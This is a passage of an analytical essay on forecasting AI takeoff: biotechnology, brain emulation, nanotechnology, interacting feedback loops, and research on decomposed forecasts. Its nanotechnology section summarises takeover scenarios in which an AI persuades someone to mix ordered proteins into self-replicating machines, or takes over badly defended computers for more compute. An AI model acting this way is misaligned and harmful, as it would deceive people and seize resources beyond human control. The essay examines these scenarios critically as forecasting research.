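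Even if all of this worked, the children would still have to grow up. Embryos implanted in 2035 would become researchers in the late 2050s at the earliest. AI might help to invent the missing step, but it can't shorten childhood. A software loop with three-month training runs could complete 80 rounds in 20 years. A takeoff that lasts a few years is too short for even one round of the biological loop, so embryo selection can't drive a fast takeoff by itself.

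Biotechnology could still set off an AI takeoff. If AI research had stalled for decades, a generation of genetically enhanced scientists might find the idea that restarted it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, suggests that genetic enhancement would most help projects that depend on "genius" more than on money or experience, and that dramatic changes to a small fraction of people might be enough. A forecaster asked what was *needed* for such a takeoff would include biotechnology, but if asked for the main cause, she would probably still name software, because it would produce most of the progress once progress became fast.

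Drugs that improve adult researchers avoid the wait. But Kokotajlo notes that existing study drugs such as modafinil don't seem to have sped up any scientific field substantially. Better drugs might, or medicine might extend the years when scientists do their best work. Neither would let anyone copy a good researcher a million times, as a computer could copy an AI.

### Copying a brain into a computer

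A brain emulation is a program that copies the structure of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. To make one, researchers need a way to scan the brain, enough neuroscience to know which details matter, and computers powerful enough to run the program. They wouldn't need to understand how the whole brain produces thought. Emulation is a mixed case because it depends on scanning and neuroscience but produces software, which people can copy and speed up without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

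Nobody knows how much detail a working emulation requires. The Uncertain Future allows for computing power anywhere from that of a supercomputer from around 2008 to a billion times more. A factor of a billion is about 30 doublings, which would take 60 years if computers doubled in power every two years. Scanning is also far from ready. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and researchers would still have to turn a wiring diagram into a program that behaves like the animal.

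*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange, mainly between the economist Robin Hanson and guest contributor Carl Shulman, about what would follow the first successful brain emulation. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought the winner might be about a year ahead of its rivals and would easily find the first few orders of magnitude of efficiency, after which gains would become much harder to find. He also expected firms to sell emulated workers and the whole world economy to start growing faster.

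Shulman thought this left out what the winning project would do with its own product. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the project can staff itself with copies. He described the result with three quantities: *s*, the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations; *h*, the amount of hardware; and *e*, the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

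ds/dt = h × e(s).

If *e* grows in proportion to s^r, then r is the same return to research that determines whether a software loop speeds up. Shulman argued that enough extra hardware would turn slow improvement into an explosion. In this simple model, ten times the hardware makes every doubling take a tenth as long, but whether the doublings get shorter or longer still depends on r.

Progress could speed up sharply at the start. Shulman imagined a government giving the project much of a nation's computing capacity, so that a staff of thousands became millions. A thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress a thousand times as fast only if they don't get in one another's way. Progress would be about 63 times as fast with the exponent λ = 0.6 that Forethought uses for software research, and about 8 times as fast with the 0.3 it uses after allowing for compute. Shulman also expected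 emulations to think faster than people, possibly by a factor of a thousand or more, which would avoid some of the difficulty of coordinating so many of them.

Hanson replied that an advantage in making emulations doesn't necessarily give a firm an advantage in making *cheaper* emulations. A firm that uses its emulated workers for its own research gives up the rent others would pay for them, and anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that only the first firm would know how to make cost-effective emulations, so its research spending would earn far more than anyone else's. Much of this dispute is about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. A forecaster who only wants to know whether takeoff is fast doesn't need to settle this, since Hanson also expected rapid growth. His claim that easy gains run out matters more to her because it is about r.

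Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist on the other side of the main debate, doubted that anyone could make emulations thousands of times more efficient without understanding how they worked. He argued that anyone who could make them that efficient could also make them more intelligent. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain much more detail than it needed, so engineers could remove a lot of it.

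The speed of an emulation takeoff may depend mostly on whether hardware, scanning or neuroscience is ready last. If hardware comes last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and their effects will build up as computers improve. Yudkowsky accepted that emulations running at a hundredth of human speed would give their owners no special advantage. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, powerful computers will already exist, which Kokotajlo calls a hardware overhang. Emulations could then run in huge numbers, or very fast, from the start. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry, lists brain emulation and biological enhancement among the routes to a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades. That seems right for embryo selection, but for emulation it depends on whether hardware comes last.

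Hanson's scenario also assumes that no other kind of machine intelligence exists. That was easier to assume in 2008 than it is now, when AI systems already do part of AI research. If ordinary AI reaches human level while researchers are still scanning the brains of small animals, brain emulation would be at most a result of the takeoff.

### Computing with living neurons

The Uncertain Future mentions a stranger possibility, which is to build an intelligence from living neurons connected in a vat instead of from chips. Brains show that neurons can support intelligence on very little power, but neurons are seriously slow. Yudkowsky put their rate at about 100 spikes a second at best, against two billion steps a second for an ordinary processor of the time. Engineers can copy software, but no one can copy what one dish of neurons has learned into another. A forecaster could reasonably leave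 living neurons in the catch-all row.

### Building computers atom by atom

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by controlling where each atom or small molecule goes. In the version the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed, tiny machines would hold reactive molecules in position until they bonded at a chosen point, repeat this to make small parts, and join the parts into larger ones. A machine of this kind might make solar cells, processors or a copy of itself. Nobody has built one that can do all this. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that no engineered manufacturing system can reproduce itself, but living cells do, which shows that self-reproduction is physically possible.

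Nanotechnology could speed up two of the hardware loops. Instead of waiting years for each new chip factory, manufacturers could have factories that copy themselves, so their number would grow exponentially. Shulman suggested that fully automated nanotechnology might double its manufacturing base in well under a week. Even at one doubling a week, a kilogram of such machinery would become a million tonnes in 30 weeks, given enough material and energy. Nanotechnology might also make chips much better. Davidson and colleagues think chip technology has six orders of magnitude of improvement left, four of which lie beyond the current way of making chips. Atomic precision is one way engineers might achieve some of those four.

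Nanotechnology could matter more by improving chips than by making the inputs to computing cheaper. Kokotajlo's impression is that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together make up less than half the cost of computing. If so, making them all free would cut the price of today's computers by less than half.

Partial self-replication might bring much less growth than full self-replication. Yudkowsky noted that a machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If it needs that chip, the number of new machines can't exceed the number of chips that ordinary factories deliver, so growth stops being exponential until the machines can make the chips too. Design is another obstacle. Yudkowsky thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was cautious about everything except debugging, because it assumed that any failure would be visible, immediate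 and free of side effects. Software engineers control every bit in a computer and still spend enormous effort finding out why programs go wrong.

Hanson doubted that nanotechnology would come before advanced AI. Manufacturers rely on a lot of expensive, intelligent labour and often don't fully understand how they achieve their quality. They would automate everything if they knew how. If complete automation requires human-level AI, nanotechnology can't lead to that AI, though it could still speed up what happens afterwards.

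Nanotechnology could also come before AI. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which it gave people enormously powerful computers, and he expected someone to use them to create an AI by brute force, without understanding much about intelligence. Nanotechnology could then reasonably be called the main cause of takeoff, unless the forecaster had decided to count its computers as hardware.

### Does the nanotechnology story assume its conclusion?

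The best-known nanotechnology scenario comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, an AI solves the protein folding problem well enough to design DNA for proteins with particular functions. It orders the molecules from commercial laboratories and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a primitive machine that can follow instructions, and the AI uses it to build better machines until it has self-replicating nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week. He also supposed that the AI thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week would give it more than 19,000 years of thinking time.

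An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, explains takeoff with a similar story. In the story, an AI near human level gains access to other computers over the internet and uses the extra computing power to invent a general-purpose molecular assembler. The assembler converts a large piece of bedrock into a supercomputer, which the AI uses to search for far better versions of itself, and it becomes superintelligent.

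J. Storrs Hall argued in *Engineering Utopia* (2008) that many such accounts of an overnight takeoff are circular, because they assume superhuman abilities at the start of the process that is supposed to produce them. For example, an AI that can invent molecular manufacturing alone, and get it to work almost at once, has already outdone every human laboratory. Hall thought a young AI would do better to specialise in what it did well and buy everything else, since the rest of the world would keep improving the things it bought. According to *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, a reply to his paper, he also expected an AI to spend most of its resources on earning money, leaving little for self-improvement.

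In his 2007 paper, Hall reviewed decades of learning programs that had stalled, but still concluded that a machine could keep improving itself. His main reason was that the scientific community seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, and a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate a whole community. He objected to the idea that an isolated machine could overtake the world in days.

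Hanson made much the same point to Yudkowsky directly. Yudkowsky had suggested that a few mail-order proteins might be enough for an AI to take over the world, because ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson answered that this assumed extreme intelligence, since a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Ribosomes might supply the machinery, but the AI would still need to have learned how to design everything else.

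One reply to Hall and Hanson is that the AI can start with a much smaller advantage. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described an AI improving so slowly that its planned changes would take 50 years. It then acquired much more computing power, perhaps by renting it or by taking over badly defended machines. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but each improvement would now run on all the new hardware and make further improvements easier. This AI doesn't need superhuman ability at the start. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* requires only that an AI be intelligent enough to understand its own design.

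Both replies make self-improvement more plausible, but neither explains how an AI would get from better software to a molecular factory. An AI could understand its own code perfectly and still not know why a molecular machine had jammed. If it becomes superhuman through software and then invents nanotechnology, the argument is no longer circular, but nanotechnology is then a product of the takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) separates the events similarly, listing a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" after progress in AI itself.

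Nanotechnology might play a bigger part if there were many AI researchers. If a company can run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, they might develop molecular manufacturing together without any one of them being superhuman. The new factories could then supply most of the growth in computing power that carried AI far beyond human level. Hall's objection doesn't apply to this scenario, but it would probably take more than a week, because the researchers would have to build and debug physical machines. As with software research, the main uncertainty is how much they could replace experiments with thought or simulation.

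In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. AlphaFold had no general intelligence, so predicting how proteins fold, the first step in the scenario, didn't require a superhuman mind. But years later, nobody has used it to build a nanocomputer. The scenario also requires the reverse skill, designing proteins to do a job, and getting thousands of parts to work together. AlphaFold made the first step look easier but provides little evidence about the later ones, where Hall's objection is strongest.

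### Are there any published probabilities?

There seem to be very few probability estimates for the part biotechnology and nanotechnology could play, and none in this literature has a defined outcome and stated conditions like Forethought's 60% estimate for a software explosion. The closest thing is an interactive tool that Kokotajlo made with Asya Bergal, which includes advanced manufacturing and human genetic enhancement among many possible changes. Users estimate how likely each one is to occur "in a strategically relevant way prior to the advent of advanced AI". Kokotajlo supplies preset answers, which he describes as his own hasty, non-expert guesses.

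An expert's answer to that question wouldn't give the probability of a takeoff by either pathway. Nanotechnology could matter a great deal before advanced AI arrives, for example by producing new weapons, without affecting how fast AI improved. The question also leaves out nanotechnology that arrives after human-level AI but early enough to drive most of the takeoff.

Without published figures, a forecaster can make her own estimate in steps. Suppose she starts with the case where nanotechnology comes first, and gives a 3% chance that self-replicating factories exist before human-level AI. If they do, she gives a 40% chance that their computers lead to a fast takeoff before her cut-off date, and if that happens, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is its main cause. Multiplying these gives 0.6%. She would then have to add the probability for the case where human-level AI develops the factories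 partway through the takeoff. This could easily be larger, and it depends on how long millions of AI researchers would need to get a molecular factory working.

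## Can the probabilities of the pathways be added up?

A forecaster can add the probabilities of her two nanotechnology cases because self-replicating factories can't first appear both before and after human-level AI. Adding the probabilities of the three feedback loops would overcount, because more than one of them might be strong enough in the same world.

Davidson and colleagues' estimates were 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, with 75% for the first two together and 90% for all three. All five assume full automation and no human obstacles. They cover the loops both separately and in combination, so we can check how the separate estimates relate to the combined ones. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Forethought's companion note explaining the reasoning, defines acceleration as each step in capability taking less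 time than the last. A step is roughly the size of the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

### Testing the numbers

The separate estimates alone leave a wide range for the chance that at least one loop is strong enough. For software (50%) and chip technology (65%), that chance could be as low as 65%, if software is strong enough only when chip technology is too. It could be as high as 100%, because the two estimates add up to 115%, which is enough to cover every possibility.

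| | Software and chip technology | All three loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one is strong enough: lowest possible | 65% | 80% |
| At least one is strong enough: if independent | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| At least one is strong enough: highest possible | 100% | 100% |
| Published estimate for the loops combined | 75% | 90% |

The figures that assume independence come from multiplying the loops' chances of failure and subtracting the product from 1. This gives 1 − (0.50 × 0.35) for the first two loops and 1 − (0.50 × 0.35 × 0.20) for all three.

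The published estimates are coherent, since neither is below the lowest possible value. (An estimate of 60% for the first two loops would have been incoherent.) But both are well below what independence would give. The gap is larger than it looks, because two loops can sometimes sustain acceleration together when neither could alone. The 75% includes those cases, so the chance that at least one of the two is strong enough *by itself* can't be more than 75%. The rule for overlapping events then gives

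P(both strong enough) ≥ 50% + 65% − 75% = 40%.

If the loops were independent, the probability would be 32.5%. The same reasoning applies to failure. There must be at least a 10% chance that none of the three loops is strong enough on its own, compared with 3.5% under independence.

These differences depend on numbers that Davidson and colleagues call very rough. If they had said 60% for chip technology and 80% for the pair, the minimum overlap would have been 30%, exactly what we would expect if the two were independent. So the arithmetic alone isn't much evidence of dependence. But Forethought also says directly that the strengths of the loops are correlated.

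Someone who accepts the published numbers should therefore treat evidence about one loop as evidence about the others. If she learned that the software loop was strong enough, she should raise her probability for chip technology from 65% to at least 80% (40/50). If she learned that the software loop was too weak, she should lower her chip technology probability to at most 50% (25/50).

### Why would the loops succeed or fail together?

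Forethought gives two reasons. Extra computing power might not make AI much more intelligent, which would weaken both hardware loops. Or extra intelligence might not help much with research, perhaps because people are already close to being limited by something other than thinking, which would weaken all three loops. This kind of uncertainty makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely.

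The estimates also share an assumption. For chip technology, Forethought starts from about five doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs. It cuts this to three because thinking is perhaps 60% of those inputs, then doubles it to six because better chips also let developers train a more capable model. It reduces that to four because the easiest improvements will run out, and makes a further, unspecified cut because many experts think the current way of making chips is close to its limits. Forethought also doubled its estimate for software, for nearly the same reason as it doubled the one for chips. If the doubling is a mistake, returns are lower in both loops. Chip technology would probably still be above the threshold of 1, at about two before the last cut, but software would fall well below it.

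A 65% chance that returns are above one may seem low when the estimate is about four, since four would have to be a very large overestimate for the true value to be one or less. Much of the remaining 35% presumably comes from doubts, common to the loops, about whether the whole calculation applies, such as whether extra intelligence would help research at all.

A single obstacle that blocks all three loops can't fully explain the published numbers. Its probability can be at most 10%, because the loops together have a 90% chance of success. Even at 10%, if the loops were otherwise independent, the chance that software or chip technology was strong enough would be 79%, above the maximum of 75%. Those two loops must share some further weakness. Weak returns to research are an obvious candidate, because both loops depend entirely on research, whereas robots could build more robots without any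 new ideas.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that extra intelligence does little for research. In that case, the software and chip-technology loops both fail, but chip production still has a 54% chance of being strong enough. In the other 80% of cases, the three loops are independent, and the chances of being strong enough are 62.5% for software, 81% for chip technology and 87% for chip production. This gives the published 50%, 65% and 80% for the separate loops, and 74% and 90% for the combinations. One plausible shared weakness is therefore enough to produce numbers like those of Davidson and colleagues, though they may have reasoned quite differently.

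### How loops strengthen one another

Loops that share causes can also reinforce each other directly. The effects of better software and better chips multiply, so Forethought adds the returns to research, r, across all the loops involved. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

Suppose r is 0.6 for both software and chip technology. With either loop alone, each doubling of effective compute would take about 59% longer than the last, so progress would slow down. Together, the loops have an r of 1.2, so each doubling would take about 11% less time than the last. This calculation ignores the extra months needed to put better chips into use, but it shows how two loops can produce an explosion together even if neither would alone.

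Human population once grew in a similar way. According to Forethought's figures, it doubled from about 200 million in the first century to 400 million in 1100. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Twice as many people could do twice as much farming and also think of better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed, largely because people chose to have smaller families, and the loop probabilities leave out human obstacles of this type.

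*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model of an economy with a network of research sectors. The model is semi-endogenous, meaning that growth comes from research but research has diminishing returns because new ideas get harder to find. Two kinds of feedback counteract these diminishing returns. The first is technological, as research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The second is economic, as higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

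A simplified network with only software and chips, and no economic feedback, shows why the links between sectors matter. Let *a* be the number of doublings of software that result from one doubling of software, through the extra research it makes possible. Let *d* be the same number for chips. Let *b* be the number of doublings of software that result from one doubling of chips, and *c* the number of doublings of chips that result from one doubling of software. If *a* and *d* are both below 1, neither sector can accelerate alone. But the two together accelerate if

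b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d).

For example, if *a* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.10. Links of 0.5 and 0.3 multiply to 0.15, which is more than 0.10 and therefore enough. If the second link is 0.1, the product is 0.05 and growth eventually slows. The links have to run in both directions. If better chips did nothing for software research, the product would be zero, however much better software helped chip research.

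Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, a date at which its equations give infinite output, within six years. Real growth would hit some limit first, so the result is better read as a sign of very rapid acceleration than as a forecast for year six. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

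Automating 5% of a sector's work would by itself speed up research there by only about 5%, but it could matter much more in a network where software is just short of the threshold. A forecaster would then find the takeoff hard to classify. Software would be its main cause, since nearly all the automation is there, but it would not have been enough without the small amount of automation elsewhere. She would also have to decide when the takeoff began, because most of the growth in such a process comes near the end of the six years.

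### What changes if software goes first?

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in a fixed order, with software first and chip production last, so a forecaster can divide up the loop estimates by asking how many loops progress would need before it accelerated. The probabilities of the different answers can be added because only one answer is correct in each possible world.

| What acceleration would require | Probability | Probability if everything above it was not enough |
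| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 50% | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | 25% | 50% |
| All three loops | 15% | 60% |
| No acceleration even with all three | 10% | 100% |

The second row is 75 − 50 and the third is 90 − 75. These probabilities add up to 100% and correspond to the three types of intelligence explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe. They also show the effect of shared causes. Chip technology has a 65% chance of being strong enough alone, but if software has proved too weak, even software and chip technology together have only a 50% chance.

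Under this division, a forecaster can raise one "hardware" probability and lower another in response to the same evidence without contradicting herself. For example, evidence that the software loop is strong makes it more likely that the chip-technology loop is strong too, but less likely that progress will need chip technology to accelerate.

To turn the table into a forecast for a particular date, she would also have to estimate when AI will automate each kind of work. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, but the 50% for software assumes that AI automates all of it. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that AI fully automates software research by that date. If software alone proves too weak, she gives a 50% chance that AI automates chip research in time, and if that isn't enough either, a 20% chance for chip production.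 If the timing of automation is independent of how strong the loops are, the three types of explosion have probabilities of 35%, 12.5% and 3%, or about 50% in total. Chip production started with the highest probability of the three loops, but an explosion that needs it is now the least likely. The total would fall further once she allowed for human obstacles and for explosions that start too slowly to count as fast.

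The later loops would also behave differently after a software explosion. Davidson and colleagues describe a rapid scenario in which software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI then greatly shortens the delays in making better chips and building factories, so the hardware loops start fast, before software progress has noticeably slowed. Without a software explosion, a forecaster would have to expect years of construction. A single probability that "chip production drives rapid growth" averages over both cases.

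In the first of them, AI might be far beyond human level before the first new factory opened, so the takeoff would already have happened. Chip production could still multiply the amount of computing by thousands, and who owned the factories would matter a great deal, but this growth would not belong in a forecast of what *caused* takeoff. The same applies to nanotechnology that AI invents afterwards. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by asking about later pathways only assuming that no earlier one has produced a takeoff.

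### The Uncertain Future

The Uncertain Future, the web tool that the earlier account of embryo selection drew on, was an early attempt to combine many technological forecasts by computer. Researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, built it because they distrusted forecasts based on one detailed story. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) argued that even experts become too confident in scenarios they can easily picture, and that policymakers then neglect other possibilities.

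The tool forecast when human-level AI would arrive. It didn't forecast how fast a takeoff would be, but it had to combine technologies in much the same way. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* divided the questions into four parts:

1. Is human-level AI possible in principle?
2. How long will it take if nothing unusual happens?
3. What if a nuclear war or other catastrophe interrupts the research?
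4. What if methods of improving human brains speed it up?

Users drew a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity, such as how long computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate. They could see experts' estimates beside each question, so someone who knew nothing about nuclear risk could use one of those and concentrate on the topics she knew.

The tool treated some technologies as steps and others as alternatives. *A5 Math* finds the probability of AI modelled on the brain by multiplying the probabilities that AI is possible in principle, that the hardware is powerful enough, and that researchers know enough neuroscience. *A6 Math* then combines this with the probability of AI built on other principles, since either kind would count as AI.

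The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* explains that the tool treated embryo selection and other biotechnology for making people more intelligent as a way to speed up the other routes to AI, rather than as a separate route. If enhanced researchers worked twice as fast, progress that a user had expected to take 20 years would take 10. The tool used a range of possible speed-ups, each with its own probability. This seems better than giving embryo selection a separate 1%, because it would most likely contribute by helping people who work on something else. A forecaster who followed this approach would remove the biotechnology row and slightly raise her probabilities for software and hardware.

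Rayhawk and colleagues built the tool as a continuous-time Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables influence others. The chance that a variable changes at any moment depends on the state of the variables that point to it. For instance, a catastrophe can interrupt AI research, so an arrow would run from catastrophes to AI research. Users could change the numbers but not the arrows, so a user who thought a small war might *speed up* research by increasing military spending had no good way to express that.

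The tool's designers had several reasons for estimating piece by piece. The Uncertain Future gives users a second estimate to compare with their overall impression, and if the two differ wildly, at least one must be wrong. Users may have combined the pieces badly in their heads, which a computer can fix. But their overall impression may also draw on knowledge that none of the pieces captured, in which case it isn't obvious which estimate to trust. Separate pieces also help two people find the belief they disagree about.

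Rayhawk and colleagues also expected many users to find that the future they thought most likely had less than half of their total probability. The probabilities of a story's steps multiply, so a story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of happening in full.

### What independence gets wrong

The Uncertain Future treated a user's uncertainty about each variable as independent of her uncertainty about all the others. The tool's designers admitted that this main assumption was false. For example, the hardware required to imitate a brain and the scanning technology required to copy it both depend on how much detail matters, so both requirements are higher if researchers have to copy individual neurons than if a coarse copy is enough.

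More general causes can link almost everything in the model. A user might be too optimistic about all technology, or science as a whole might move faster or slower than she expects. Either would shift many of her estimates in the same direction. The designers concluded that their model gave too little probability to AI arriving extremely early and to very long stagnation.

If the parts tend to succeed together, treating them as independent makes the total too low when all of them are needed and too high when any one is enough. Suppose that, of the three steps to brain-like AI, hardware and neuroscience each have a 50% probability of success by some date, and the third step has a 90% probability. If the steps are independent, the probability that all three happen is 22.5%. If hardware and neuroscience always succeed or fail together, and the third step is independent of them, it is 45%. Now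 suppose two alternative routes to AI have probabilities of 40% and 50%. If they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 70%. If the less likely route succeeds only when the other does, it is 50%.

If the parts of a forecast tend to succeed together, assuming they are independent makes a chain of steps look too unlikely and a set of alternatives look too likely. A forecast that combines several pathways, each with its own chain of steps, contains both errors. They might partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much without modelling the shared causes.

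The Uncertain Future also left out a feedback loop. It accounted for enhanced people speeding up AI research, but not for them speeding up research into enhancement. The omission would matter little over a few years, because children take time to grow up, but the tool covered six decades.

### Putting the shared causes into the model

Researchers on the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project instead set out to map the arguments about dangerous AI as a network, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part about takeoff. Each node is a disputed question, and each arrow shows how the answer to one question should change the probability of an answer to another. The arrows don't have to represent causes. For example, if human-level AI is coming soon, there are probably few breakthroughs left to make, although the date doesn't cause the number of breakthroughs.

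The model has two paths to an intelligence explosion. The software path needs human-level AI and three further conditions. Improvements in intelligence must not become much harder to find, intelligence must have no ceiling just above the human level, and further progress must depend mainly on intelligence, not on physical processes that nobody can speed up. On the hardware path, AI researchers improve hardware, which allows more AI researchers to run. For this to become explosive, hardware progress must grow with the number of researchers, improvements must not become much harder to find, and hardware must still have plenty of room to improve. The number of AI researchers could then explode even if none of them became more capable.

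Both paths need human-level AI, so a forecaster who doubts that anyone will build it lowers both probabilities at once. Other shared questions affect estimates throughout the model. If she decides that intelligence is hard to improve around the human level, she should expect AI to need more separate breakthroughs, with a smaller jump at each one, and economic growth to be slower afterwards even if there is no explosion. The model adjusts each estimate for her, whereas with a list of separate probabilities she would have to remember to do it by hand. However, she must specify how strongly each answer affects the others. The project had not finished doing this for the takeoff part. It had no settled definition of a "fundamental breakthrough", for instance, so it could offer only broad ranges for how many remained.

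The project also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a discontinuity, a sudden jump in capability that doesn't come from AI improving itself. A jump might happen if one missing piece made everything else work. Brain emulation is a likely example, since an emulation project that is 99% complete probably wouldn't have close to 99% of a brain's abilities. A hardware overhang could also cause a jump, whatever kind of AI came first.

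Combining the loop probabilities would therefore leave out some ways for a takeoff to be fast. According to the project's summary of well-known views, Robin Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a discontinuity, but he does expect the economy to double every few weeks or months. When there is no explosion, the model starts from the speed-ups that came with agriculture and industry, which by themselves suggest the next doubling time might be days to weeks. A forecaster who expects growth like that from ordinary investment and trade, with no loop that keeps accelerating, would have to put it in the catch-all row, which might then need much more than 3%.

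## Are forecasts made in parts more accurate than one overall estimate?

People who call a forecast in parts "more informative" than a single number may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the total can be calculated from the parts. Anyone who knows the forecaster's probability for each main cause can add them up to get her 40% for takeoff, but someone who knows only the 40% can't work out the parts. This would be true even if she had divided up the 40% at random, so it isn't evidence that the parts reflect any knowledge.

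They may mean that the total computed from the parts is closer to the truth than the one she would have given directly. If her beliefs were perfectly coherent, both methods would give the same number. Splitting a forecast can therefore improve its accuracy only by correcting mistakes that people make when they form one overall impression, and it can also introduce new ones. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

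Or they may mean that the parts are more useful, either for deciding what to do or for finding where two people disagree. For decisions, the parts have to be accurate, and they can be poor even when the total is good. Suppose the right numbers were 15% for software and 20% for hardware, not her 25% and 10%. Her total would be exactly right, but a funder who divided a monitoring budget between algorithms and chips in proportion to her estimates would spend 71% of it on algorithms instead of 43%. Finding a disagreement requires less accuracy, since two people can see which number they differ on even if both of their numbers are bad.

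### When do errors cancel?

Takeoff will either happen or it won't, so the "error" in a probability here means the gap between the forecaster's probability and the one a careful person would reach with all the evidence now available.

Leave out the catch-all, and suppose that each of the four pathway estimates has a typical error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error of the total is then √(4 × 5²), or 10 points. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, less of the error cancels. For *n* estimates that each have a typical error *s*, with a correlation ρ between the errors of any two, the rule is

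error of the total = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the total |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 points |
| 0.25 | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 16 points |
| 1 | 20 points |

If her direct estimate of takeoff has a typical error of 15 points, adding up the parts is more accurate when their errors are independent and slightly less accurate when their errors correlate at 0.5. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.42.

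This is a correlation between her mistakes, not between the events. Only one technology can be the main cause of a takeoff, but she can still overestimate all four, as she would if she were too optimistic about how soon AI will automate research. Other mistakes push two estimates in opposite directions. If she counts some hardware takeoffs under software, the software row is too high and the hardware row is too low by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

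The example also assumes that all four errors are the same size, which is unrealistic. Suppose the typical errors are 9 points for software, 4 for hardware and 1 each for the other two. If they are independent, the total still has an error of about 10 points. Removing every error except the one for software would only reduce that to 9, so she would gain more by spending an hour on the software estimate than by dividing nanotechnology into three kinds.

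Shared bias compounds when a forecaster multiplies estimates instead of adding them. If five parts of a sum are each 10% too low, the sum is 10% too low. If five factors in a product are each 10% too low, the product is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of what it should be, or 41% too low. Independent errors do less harm because they partly cancel, so five factors with a typical error of 10% each give a product with a typical error of about 22%. MacGregor (2001), in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns about correlated errors in multiplied estimates.

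### Experiments with quantities

Most experiments on decomposition (estimating something from its parts) have tested estimates of quantities found in almanacs and company reports, because the experimenters could look up the answers.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five problems each. About half of the students estimated each quantity directly. The rest estimated its parts, and the experimenters did the arithmetic. One problem was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Students given the problem in parts estimated the population, the size of an average family, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the packs used per owner and the percentage of film that was colour.

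Accuracy was measured with an error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5. In the first group of students, the median ratio for the film problem was 21.1 for direct estimates and 2.1 for estimates made in parts. For the weight of tobacco produced in the United States, the medians were 103.2 and 2.1. Across the three groups, estimates made in parts did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one.

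Splitting helped most on the problems that the students knew least about. It made almost no difference for the number of families in the country, where direct estimates were already within a factor of 1.4. On the hardest problem, the number of postcards that schools sent in for a radio contest, it reduced the median error in one group from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148. That is a large improvement, but an estimate that far off still isn't much use.

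MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting an estimate into parts helps mainly with large, unfamiliar numbers. They recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and gave them ten problems, four with small answers and six with answers in the millions or billions.

| Quantity (United States, unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
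| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
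| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
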